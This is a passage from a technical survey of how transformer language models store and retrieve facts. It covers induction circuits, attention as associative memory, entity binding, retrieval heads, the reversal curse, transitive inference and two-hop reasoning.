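*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same circuit in a model trained on a different task. The two-layer model read a list of pairs of images, each with a label for which image ranked higher, and then had to give the label for one of the listed pairs. Accuracy jumped after about 12,000 training steps, just as the second-layer heads began to attend to the matching label. The circuit was more complicated than the two-head account, though. The head whose removal did the most damage did little matching itself, and seemed to pass on information the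 matching heads needed.

### An associative memory written by the prompt

Each position gives the second head a *key* $k_j$, which the head compares with the current position's *query* $q$, and a *value* $v_j$, which it copies. Suppose that the head used the dot products directly as weights. Its output would be

$$\sum_j (k_j^{\top} q)\, v_j = \Bigl(\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}\Bigr) q .$$

The matrix in brackets is a sum of outer products, as in the linear associative memory, but its pairs come from the prompt instead of from training. Real attention applies a softmax to the dot products:

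$$\sum_j \frac{\exp(\beta\, k_j^{\top} q)}{\sum_l \exp(\beta\, k_l^{\top} q)}\; v_j ,$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the head prefers the best match. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, a key whose scaled score is 5 above all the others gets only 1.5% of the attention. With a lead of 13.8 it gets 99%. A prompt ten times as long would need a lead only 2.3 larger, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the length.

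Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, showed that this formula also describes a modern version of Hopfield's network. The network stores patterns as the columns of a matrix $X$ and updates its state $\xi$ by

$$\xi \leftarrow X \operatorname{softmax}(\beta X^{\top} \xi).$$

One update is an attention lookup that uses the patterns as both keys and values. A transformer adds learned matrices that compute the queries, keys and values from the running vectors.

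Hopfield's original network can hold about $0.14d$ patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the modern one's capacity grows exponentially with $d$. It can hold at least $\sqrt{p}\, c^{(d-1)/4}$ random patterns, with a failure probability of $p$. In one of their examples, $c \approx 3.15$, $d = 20$ and $p = 0.001$, which guarantees only 7 patterns. With the same $c$ and $p$ but $d = 128$, a common size for the keys of one head, the guarantee rises to about $10^{14}$.

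This advantage over a weight matrix is smaller than it seems. A weight matrix has $d^2$ numbers however many facts it stores, while $X$ gains a column of $d$ numbers with every pattern. Attention keeps the pairs in a list, so the theorem is about how many keys the softmax can distinguish. Prompts are also far shorter than $10^{14}$ tokens.

Similar keys are a more practical problem. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of a pattern as its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. The retrieval error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows, but if several patterns are close together, the network returns something near their average. A prompt that mentions two people called Anna could cause such a blend. Another limit is that a softmax never gives a wrong match a weight of exactly zero. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) replaces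 the softmax with functions that can, which makes exact retrieval possible.

The two kinds of memory compare as follows, for one $d \times d$ matrix and one attention head whose keys and values each have $d_h$ numbers.

| | Weight matrix | Attention over the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| When the pair is written | During training, usually over many updates | As the model reads the prompt, in a single pass |
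| What limits the size | The number of weights | The length of prompt that the model can handle |
| How exact the match is | All facts with overlapping keys interfere | Weaker matches fade exponentially, but near-duplicates blend |
| How long it lasts | Until further training or an edit | Until the prompt is gone |
| Multiplications per query | $d^2$, however many facts it holds | About $2 n d_h$ for $n$ tokens |

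For $d = 1{,}000$ and $d_h = 128$, the two lookups take the same amount of computation at about 3,900 tokens. With a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the attention lookup in one head takes about 26 times as much computation as the matrix lookup, and a model has many heads.

### The circuit is itself stored in weights

The induction circuit needs three associative memories in its weights. Two are the matrices from the second layer that link each token to its mark and to its unembedding. The third is in the first layer, where

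$$\sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^{\top}$$

links the vector $p_t$ for each position to the one before it. None of the three contains a fact about Anna, but they do have to contain "Anna" and "Rome" as tokens. Bietti and colleagues could see this dependence in their models. When the same few characters began the special pairs in every training text, the second head worked only for those characters. When the characters varied, it worked for any repeated character. A large model can copy an unfamiliar name because it has learned to match and copy the tokens that make up the name.

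The circuit must also improve the model's predictions during training, or the model won't learn it. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) notes that there are few consistent repetitions to exploit if each word depends only on the one before it, with the same probabilities in every text. Copying helps when pairs of words recur within a text, as "Avada Kedavra" does in a text about Harry Potter.

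In experiments by Bietti and colleagues, the models first learned the pairs that held across all texts, and later the circuit. Within the circuit, the output matrix had to be learned before the two matching matrices. Early in training, attention is spread evenly over the text, but the right token always appears in it, while any other token might not. This is enough for the output matrix to learn which unembedding belongs to which token. Once it has, attending to the right position lowers the loss, which gives the matching matrices a useful signal. Bietti and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, one gradient step on each matrix is enough to learn the circuit, starting with the output matrix and working backwards.

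### Keeping facts apart

In "Anna was born in Rome", the token before "Rome" is "in", so marking "Rome" with the previous token doesn't link it to Anna. If the prompt also gives Ben's birthplace, the model needs another way to record which city goes with which person, a problem called *binding*.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts which state that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask for Bob's city. The answer, Bangkok, takes one fact from the prompt and one from the weights. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair a matching label, which it adds to their vectors. For the $k$-th pair, with person $e$ and country $a$, the vectors are

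$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping labels in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. They estimated the difference between the first and second label from 500 prompts, then added it to one country's vector and subtracted it from the other's. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. The test compared only the two people's cities, so the model nearly always gave the other person's city. Swapping the people's labels instead had the same effect, and swapping both brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

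The labels were partly interchangeable between tasks. In prompts about three people, accuracy was 88% with labels estimated from the same task, 71% with labels from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with labels from a task with short biographies. Guessing would give 33%. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model bound items differently.

The labels seem to depend on the order in which the pairs appear. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found directions in the models' internal vectors that encode this order, and changing a vector along them changed which items the model paired. A model can compute that Bob's pair is the second one and store that in its vectors, after which it no longer needs the original positions. This could explain why Feng and Steinhardt also found that moving the items' position encodings past each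 other had little effect on the answers.

Finding a fact by its order alone works badly in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed a test that separates three ways of finding the answer. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is about Tim. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is about Ann. They took the final position's running vector from the prompt about Ann, just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the run on the prompt about Tim. If the vector encodes "the second pair", the model should now answer "jam". If it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it points directly to "pie", the model should answer "pie".

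All three signals, based on order, name and pointer, affected the answers. In a small Gemma model with lists of 20 groups, order determined the answer almost completely at the start and end of the list, but in only about 20% of cases in the middle. The order signal was less precise there, and many of the other answers came from nearby groups. The name and pointer signals were sharper and helped the model find the right group. A formula that combined all three signals predicted the model's probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Order alone scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability.

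The model needs a pointer because attention lets a word draw only on itself and the words before it. If the question is who loves tea, the model has to find "Tim", but the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later in the prompt. The model first has to get from "tea" to a pointer to "Tim". To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues transferred a vector from a prompt whose answer was "cod" into one that never mentioned cod. The model didn't output "cod", but it did when they made the transfer one layer later, after retrieval.

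They also put up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups. This blurred the order signal further, especially in the first half of the text, and weakened the signal from the name. They suggest this is one reason models often miss information in the middle of long prompts.

### Retrieval heads

In large models, a small share of the heads does most of the copying. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked models about it. They counted a head as copying a token if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the one the model was writing. Only about 3–6% of heads did this for more than a tenth of the tokens. After further training, models mostly used the same heads as before.

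When Wu and colleagues disabled some of these *retrieval heads*, models gave incomplete answers. For example, given a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more heads disabled, models made up fluent but false answers. In Mistral-7B, disabling retrieval heads made little difference on standard tests when the model answered at once, but a large difference when it wrote out a chain of thought. This makes sense because a model has to read its earlier steps in the same way as the rest of the prompt.

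*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that a score based on literal copying can miss heads that find relevant passages by meaning, for instance when the answer is a paraphrase.

The set of active heads also changes from token to token. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that about 13 heads in Llama-3.1-8B copied a typical token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least one. Disabling the heads that were active for each token ruined retrieval, while disabling the same number from a fixed list of the strongest heads did much less damage. The comparison somewhat favors the active heads, because Lin and colleagues chose them after seeing which heads attended to the right token. Still, when they disabled 20 of the active heads at each step, accuracy fell to zero even though several heads from the fixed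 list became active in their place. A list of a model's top retrieval heads is therefore useful as an average, but it omits heads that help retrieve only some tokens.

### When the prompt and the weights disagree

If a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, retrieval favours London and recall favours Warsaw. Suppose retrieval adds $a\,u_{\text{London}}$ to the running vector, recall adds $b\,u_{\text{Warsaw}}$ to the same vector, and the two unembeddings are orthogonal and of equal length. London then scores higher if $a > b$. In this simple picture, the outcome depends on both how strongly the model retrieves the statement and how well it knows the fact.

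The results of Fouilhé and colleagues on model size and wording are consistent with this account. Larger models tend to store facts better, which makes $b$ larger. Rewording a question leaves the weights unchanged, so it must affect how strongly the model recalls the fact, how strongly it retrieves the statement, or both.

A model can also learn when to rely on the prompt. In a toy task from Bietti and colleagues, a few characters in each text are always followed by the same character, picked at random for that text, while the successors of the other characters follow the statistics of Shakespeare's English. When a character comes up again, its earlier successor may have been either fixed or a coincidence. The trained models usually copied the earlier successor. But when that successor was among the most likely in ordinary English, they tended to rely on the general statistics instead.

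Bayes' rule explains why this is sensible. Suppose that one character in ten has a special successor, chosen evenly from the 65 characters in the data. If a successor with a normal probability of 30% appears once in the prompt, the chance that it is special is only 0.6%. If its normal probability is 0.01%, the chance is 94%. In this task, the less likely a pair is according to the weights, the more the model should rely on the prompt.

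Real prompts are harder to judge, because "the capital of Poland is London" may be the premise of a story or a mistake. The two routes also may not stay separate. In the toy models, the matrix for general statistics drifted from its expected form late in training. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the matrix had begun to use the retrieved token as an input, which would help determine which source the model uses.

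### The same questions with invented names

Stored knowledge can also affect how a model uses a prompt that contains no deliberate falsehoods. To measure this, *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) builds two matching collections of more than 6,000 documents each from the database Wikidata. One uses real names. The other changes the dates and replaces the names consistently, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The facts and links are otherwise the same, so a difference in a model's performance between the two should come from what it already knows.

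The main test has 1,200 questions that each combine two to four facts. GPT-5-mini's scores, from 0 to 100, measure how many words its answers share with the correct ones.

| What the model receives | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 21.6 | 0.2 |
| All the documents it needs, plus distractors | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| The results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 |
| The results of several searches, with reasoning in between | 54.3 | 38.1 |

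When the prompt contained the right documents, the models did no better with real names than with invented ones. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with real names, which could be chance, but gpt-oss-20b scored 66.4 with real names and 76.7 with invented ones. Gu and colleagues think stored knowledge distracts models from the documents. The scoring may also contribute to the gap, because a model that knows another name for the right answer could give it and lose points.

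Stored knowledge helped a great deal when the model had to search for the documents. A single search found 56% of the relevant documents when the names were real and 45% when they were invented. The search system used a language model, so it probably benefited from familiar names too. A model can also fill in a missing document from memory if the names are real.

Real names gave just as clear an advantage when models had to get from one page to another by following links. Given only the links, GPT-5-mini reached the target in 50.8% of cases with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. Letting it read the pages raised its success rate with invented names to 30.6% but hardly changed the rate with real names (52.3%). In 48% of steps with real names and only the links, its written reasoning included something that hadn't appeared on any page so far. One model, whose target was the Brussels metropolitan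 area, chose the link to Ghent because it recalled that Ghent is in Belgium.

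## Reversing a fact and inferring an order, from weights and from the prompt

The facts a model has learned imply others it has never seen. If the composer of a piece is Uriah Hawthorne, then Uriah Hawthorne composed that piece. If Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Anna is taller than Carl. In experiments on reversing facts, models do far better with facts in the prompt than with facts in their weights, but some experiments on inferring an order have found the opposite.

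### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3, which means they trained the finished model further, on facts about invented celebrities. Some facts always began with the name, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always began with the description. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The data also included facts about other celebrities in both orders, to help the model learn that such facts are reversible. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows.

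| Order in the training data | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order | Reverse order, with the fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The reversed facts did not show up in the model's probabilities either. Given a description, a model that had learned the name-first version assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the data.

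GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't know in which order the training text stated these facts, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

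*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a fact requires a valid inverse relation. Swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always produce one, since "John is tall" doesn't imply that tall is John. A reversed question can also have many right answers, such as "Who was born in Rome?" Having several right answers can't explain the failure to reverse facts about invented celebrities, because each description fitted only one person.

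### Why a one-way store predicts the failure

A linear associative memory stores Hay's birthplace as $u_{\text{Showing}}\, e_{\text{Hay}}^{\top}$, which maps "Hay" to "Showing" but not back. Suppose that each item has a single random vector of length one, used for both input and output. Storing the fact then raises the score of "Showing" given "Hay" by 1, but it raises the score of "Hay" given "Showing" by only

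$$(e_{\text{Hay}}^{\top} e_{\text{Showing}})^2 \approx \frac1d ,$$

which is 0.001 for $d = 1{,}000$.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that longer training doesn't close this gap. Its model is a single matrix between fixed random embeddings, trained with the usual softmax loss. Every pair except one appears in both orders. If $d$ is large enough, the model can learn the remaining pair in one direction as accurately as we like while its loss in the other direction stays high. This fits the finding that the extra celebrities didn't help GPT-3. Such a matrix stores each reversed pair as a separate entry and has nowhere to store the general rule that a relation is reversible.

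Learned embeddings don't automatically let a model reverse a fact. In Ravfogel and colleagues' construction, the embedding of "Hay" contains the code for "Showing", but nothing puts "Hay" into the embedding of "Showing". Berglund and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in the MLPs of large models, because a training step on "A is B" only trains the model to predict B from A. A model that scores pairs by $e_y^{\top} e_x$, like the version of Node2Vec that Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied, has no such asymmetry, but it would also have to give "John" after "tall" the same score as "tall" after "John".

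### The same data in the prompt and in training

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared finetuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. On the celebrity data, the model reversed the facts almost perfectly with all the documents in its prompt, but its accuracy was near zero after plain finetuning.

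This test offered four names to choose from, so random guessing would have scored 25%. The finetuned model did worse because it always chose names that had been answers in training, and none of these was correct. Its score reflects this bias as well as the missing link. The probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured are clearer evidence that the link is missing.

The prompt had a smaller advantage on 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The nonsense words may partly explain this, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the model worse at using the prompt.

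Lampinen and colleagues also tested syllogisms. For example, the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", choosing from six statements. The finetuned model did somewhat better than chance, but the model with the documents in its prompt did much better than the finetuned one. Word association could explain the finetuned model's partial success. Associating X with Y and Y with Z makes "All X are Z" more likely, which is right for some syllogisms but wrong for most forms, such as those where "some" replaces "all".

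Finetuned models reversed facts better when the facts belonged to a larger structure. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the words with nonsense. The finetuned model reversed these facts more often than chance. If the training data state that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, a model can also use the wings to infer that eagles are birds. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better, except for categories for which the data gave only the parent category, which were hard with either method.

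Putting documents in the prompt helps only if the model is good at using them. On some tests, including the syllogisms in the larger structure, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the documents in its prompt than after finetuning.

Lampinen and colleagues then expanded the training data by prompting a language model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to draw conclusions by combining each document with the others. For the celebrities, finetuning on the original data plus these inferences worked about as well as putting the original data in the prompt, and on other tests it often worked better. The additions contained no new information about the world. The weights can evidently store reversed facts, but ordinary training doesn't derive them.

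### Training the missing direction

Several other remedies also train the model on the reverse direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversals than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. Models that learn to fill in blanks also do better on reversals. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), one such model, GLM, got about 80% on a set of reversed questions, while Llama got 0%.

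Training a model to fill in blanks can amount to practising the reversed question, because when the blank in "A is B" covers A, the model has to predict A from B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether this matters. On the celebrity data, training with blanks gave 86.4% accuracy on reversals for BERT-Large, which can attend in both directions, and 45.0% for Gemma-3 4B, which can't. When the blank never covered A, accuracy fell to 0% on this and two other datasets.

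The successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, as in a lookup table, rather than as one fact that they could read in both directions. In the MLPs, the vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear classifier also did poorly at distinguishing the difference vector between a fact and its reverse from the difference vector between a fact and certain other facts. These results don't rule out a nonlinear link between the two entries.

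Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to avoid training on reversed facts. They added statements that link each item to itself, such as "The name of Mia is Mia". To see why this could help, suppose that Mia's husband is Leo. Make a table with a column for each person in the question and a row for each possible answer:

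$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{Mia} \to \text{Mia} & \text{Leo} \to \text{Mia} \\ \text{Mia} \to \text{Leo} & \text{Leo} \to \text{Leo} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without the self-links, only the bottom left entry has to be 1, and the table with the smallest nuclear norm has zeros everywhere else. With the self-links, the nuclear norm is smallest at $x = 1$, for the same reason that a factored matrix fills in Raul's French. The relation's vector then has to distinguish Mia from Leo. In the proof, it does so because "wife" and "husband" have exactly opposite vectors, but Ma and colleagues chose those vectors by hand.

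In experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 random couples, sentences like "The wife of Mia's husband is Mia" raised accuracy on reversals from zero to about 50%. These sentences already contain the reverse relation, and "The name of Mia is Mia", which does not, didn't work. Accuracy also fell from nearly 100% for one-token names to 10% for three-token names, so the method is far from a general solution.

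### Knowing a fact without being able to use it

Models trained from scratch also fail to reverse facts, so the failure isn't specific to finetuning on a small dataset. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 20,000 facts and the reverses of 19,800 of them. The models recalled the other 200 facts and could reverse them when they were in the prompt. When the facts were not in the prompt, accuracy on those 200 reversals was close to zero, despite the examples of reversal in training.

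The problem also occurs in tasks other than reversal. In another test, the models learned thousands of codebooks, each with its own rule for replacing 40 symbols. They could recite a codebook in full but couldn't encode a message with entries they had seen only in the codebook's definition. Lampinen and colleagues call the missing ability *latent learning*, after experiments in which rats explored a maze when they weren't hungry and later went straight to the food.

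With retrieval, the models did well on the questions they had failed in both tests. Lampinen and colleagues put the relevant training document back into the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. They always supplied the right document, so the experiment didn't test whether a system could find it. The models also had practice at reversal, because one eighth of the reversal training sequences contained a fact and its reverse together. Without these sequences, accuracy on the held-out reversals was only around 12%, even with retrieval.

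### One number for each item

Geerts and colleagues studied *transitive inference*, which means working out that A ranks above C from the facts that A ranks above B and B above C. They kept seven images in the same order, A to G, throughout training so that a small transformer would store the order in its weights. The model was given two neighbouring images and had to output $+1$ if the first ranked higher and $-1$ otherwise. The rest of the prompt contained only irrelevant pairs. When tested on all pairs, the model scored above chance however far apart the two images were in the order. It was more accurate for images further apart, a pattern that psychologists call the *symbolic distance effect* in people and animals.

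A table of neighbouring pairs has no entry for A and C. But suppose that the model learns one number $s$ for each item and outputs the difference. Then

$$s_A - s_C = (s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C),$$

and if both differences on the right are positive, so is the one on the left. With neighbours exactly 1 apart, A and C score 2, and A and G score 6. A small error in the numbers could flip a score of 1 but hardly a score of 6, which accounts for the distance effect.

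A model that adds separate contributions from two inputs can't give arbitrary answers about particular pairs. This helps it infer an order, but it is a weakness when the inputs are a person and a relation, as with the birthplaces and homes of Anna and Ben. The numbers don't have to be in the embeddings. Geerts and colleagues used fixed vectors for the images, so their model must have stored the order in later weights.

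Trainable embeddings can form a line. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer transformers on neighbouring pairs from orders of 10 to 20 items. With 15 items, the main direction of the embeddings had a correlation of 0.96 with the true rank. Singh explains this with a simplified model in which an item's number is the dot product of its embedding with a fixed direction. Anything in the embedding perpendicular to that direction makes it longer without changing an answer, so weight decay removes it. If neighbours must be at least $\gamma$ apart, the shortest embeddings are equally spaced around zero:

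$$s_i = \gamma\left(i - \frac{N-1}{2}\right), \qquad i = 0, \dots, N-1 .$$

The trained embeddings were more spread out at the ends. One explanation is that the real loss keeps falling as gaps widen, and widening a gap at the ends adds less to the embeddings' total squared length. Widening the gap next to an end item moves one item outwards, while widening a gap in the middle moves about half of them. For seven items, the increase in total squared length is twice as large in the middle. This explains the spacing better than Singh's suggestion that it arises because the end items have only one neighbour, since the simplified model already includes that and still gives equal spacing.

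It is unclear how robust this arrangement is. Singh's models lost some of the ability with further training, and the results come from the point in training when each model did best on the test pairs. They never formed a line without weight decay, whereas the models of Geerts and colleagues inferred distant pairs with almost none.

### An order in the prompt

For comparison, Geerts and colleagues put a new order in every prompt and, during training, asked only about neighbouring pairs that the prompt listed. The model learned an induction circuit and copied the matching label. When asked about two items further apart, it did no better than chance unless one item was at an end of the order. End items are easy because they are always the higher or always the lower item in the pairs the prompt lists.

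With different training, the same network could answer questions about distant pairs from the prompt. It learned to do so when training included such questions. It also succeeded after training on a different task, *linear regression*. Each prompt in that task gave example inputs and outputs of a linear function, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. The function changed with every prompt, so the model had to work it out from the examples. Without any training on orders, this model then inferred the order of distant pairs and showed the distance effect. If it treats the labels $+1$ and $-1$ as outputs of a linear function, fitting them gives each item a number, just as training the weights does. Its attention showed no sign of an induction circuit.

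Geerts and colleagues then tried to produce a similar change in Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3 and GPT-5 models by changing only the wording of the prompt. They asked the models to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle, and to answer yes or no without reasoning. The number line worked better than the circle in every model but the smallest, especially when the order in the prompt contradicted real sizes. This fits the idea that models can use a linear arrangement, but nobody examined the models' internals to check. The difference may also have arisen because the circle prompt was confusing.

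Large models can infer orders from a prompt without such hints, though their accuracy then tends to fall as items get further apart in the order. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, compared familiar orders, such as countries by population, with invented ones in the prompt, such as people by height. In 15 of 18 language models, accuracy rose with distance for familiar orders and fell with distance for invented ones. With a chain of thought, 18 of 19 models used more tokens for invented orders than for familiar ones, and the number increased with distance. Forty human participants, who had learned one order by practice and read others on the screen, showed the same reversal in accuracy.

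Russin and colleagues conclude that people and models use a learned geometry to judge familiar orders and work out new ones step by step. The evidence for geometry is weaker in the large models than in the small ones, because a language model may have learned each country's population as a separate fact. It could then order the countries by population without inferring the order from pairs.

The two methods can also conflict. Russin and colleagues gave a small transformer a prompt that reversed an order it had learned well. The model mostly followed the order in its weights when it answered directly, but increasingly followed the prompt when it could write out intermediate steps. It needed more steps for items further apart.

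### Why the results differ

The difference between finetuning and training from scratch doesn't explain the contrast. The models in *Latent learning* failed at reversals after training from scratch, while Russin and colleagues finetuned an already trained transformer on a single order and still saw the distance effect. Both experiments used small models, so large ones could behave differently.

A better explanation is that the ordering experiments train the model on every neighbouring pair in both orders, "A ranks above B" and "B ranks below A", so they never test whether it can reverse a fact it has learned in only one direction. Noroozizadeh and colleagues likewise needed links in both directions for their path-finding task. The two tasks also require different kinds of answer. A model with one number per item can answer a reversed comparison by changing the sign of the difference, but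 answering "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" requires finding one name out of many, which can't be done from a rank.

When the facts are in the prompt, results depend on what the model has learned to do with a prompt. The small transformers of Geerts and colleagues copied because their training had only required copying. Gemini's training data included a vast amount of text in which one sentence restates or builds on another. The effects of removing the paired sequences in *Latent learning* and of regression training directly support this explanation.

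The idea that a shared geometry lets models go beyond the facts they were trained on is still a conjecture. The experiments with categories partly support it, since reversals worked better there than for isolated celebrities. But when Lampinen and colleagues drew the wrong answers from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one, their small models did worse. The learned structure may have indicated roughly where the answer belonged without identifying it. A more direct test would train a model on the same one-way facts with and without a surrounding structure while also measuring or altering the geometry, but none of these experiments did that.

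## Two-step questions: what the experiments find

A model that has learned both that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing can usually say where Russ's spouse was born if it writes out the intermediate step. If it has to answer at once, its accuracy ranges from chance to nearly perfect, depending on where the two facts are and how the model learned them.

### The compositionality gap

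Press and colleagues named this problem the *compositionality gap* in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023). The gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it answers both one-hop questions correctly. If 100 questions meet this condition and the model answers only 60 of them correctly, the gap is 40%. This restriction separates a failure to combine facts from a failure to recall them. Press and colleagues found a large gap in several models with up to 175 billion parameters.

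Balesni and colleagues later tested 19 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3.1, on questions about real people, works and organisations, such as who founded the record label of the band The Centurians. They kept only the questions for which a model knew both facts. The models did much better with a chain of thought. Without one, many scored zero on most categories of question. The gap seemed smaller in larger models.

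### Memorised answers and shortcuts

A correct answer to a two-hop question about real facts doesn't prove that the model combined two facts, because the training text may already contain the answer. Many web pages mention that John Lennon, who performed "Imagine", was married to Yoko Ono, and some may answer the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" almost word for word. A model that memorised such a sentence needs only one lookup to answer the question.

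A model can also take a shortcut that skips the bridge entity. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which is also the country that appears most often near her name, so a model could get it right without knowing the year. Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

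Another filter is to delete part of the question. If a model still gives the right answer when the question omits the person's name, or the relation that leads to the bridge entity, it probably didn't need both hops. Balesni and colleagues applied this filter to their real-world questions, but they don't consider it sufficient, since nobody can thoroughly search a full training corpus for memorised answers. They interpret the work of Yang and colleagues as implying that memorisation explains most, but not all, of the success on real facts.

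Invented facts avoid both problems. No web page mentions where Russ's spouse was born, and nothing about Russ makes Showing a likely guess.

### Two invented facts, learned separately

Balesni and colleagues made four kinds of training example for their 693 triplets of person, spouse and city. Two were one-hop questions about the marriage and the spouse's birthplace. The other two were the two-hop question with a chain of thought and the same question with only the answer. Every example came in 30 wordings.

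For 450 of the triplets, the training data included all four kinds, to give the models practice at combining facts. For the other 243, it included only the one-hop questions. This came to 68,580 examples. The test consisted of the two-hop questions about those 243 triplets.

Balesni and colleagues finetuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these data. All four learned the individual facts and could usually answer the new two-hop questions if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance.

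Accuracy alone could hide partial success, such as ranking the right city second. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss for Llama and Qwen. Throughout training, it was nearly the same on the right answers as on answers shuffled at random between the test questions. The models' probabilities gave no sign that they favored the correct city, Showing, over any other spouse's birthplace. Two attempts to fix this by changing how the network stored or processed the facts also failed.

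One objection is that finetuning may store facts differently from the original training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, avoided this by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, and one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask for the birthday of someone's friend. When the training text contained only single facts, the models answered 97% of one-hop questions correctly but only 1% of two-hop questions, even after training on two-hop questions about other people. Models with 124 million to 774 million parameters all showed this gap.

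Karmim and colleagues then added two-hop statements to the original training text for only one group of people. Some statements named the friend and some didn't, and they were written either as ordinary sentences or as bare triples. They then trained the models on questions about three quarters of this group. The table shows the models' accuracy on two-hop questions about the remaining quarter and about people outside the group.

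| Two-hop statements in the training text | People in the group | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that don't name the friend | 54% | 1% |
| Triples that don't name the friend | 71% | 1% |
| All four kinds | 76% | 1% |

The added statements never helped the models answer two-hop questions about other people. Forgetting the single facts doesn't explain this, because with all four kinds of statement the models still answered 82% of one-hop questions about those people. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2% for everyone.

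Even the 76% may not reflect composition. A sentence that gives the birthday of a person's friend without naming the friend already answers a two-hop question, so the models may have stored it as one more fact about the first person. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that their models learned associations for particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts. In path-star graphs, by contrast, models trained mostly on single links could choose the first step towards a goal several links away. This suggests that their success depended on something these biographies lack.

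### One invented fact and one familiar fact

Balesni and colleagues got a different result when only the first fact was new. They finetuned Llama 3 8B on 17 small sets of facts that link fictional people to real things, for instance that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about the real things without naming them, for example who created Nadia's favourite programming language (Martin Odersky). The model had never seen a question that combined the two facts.

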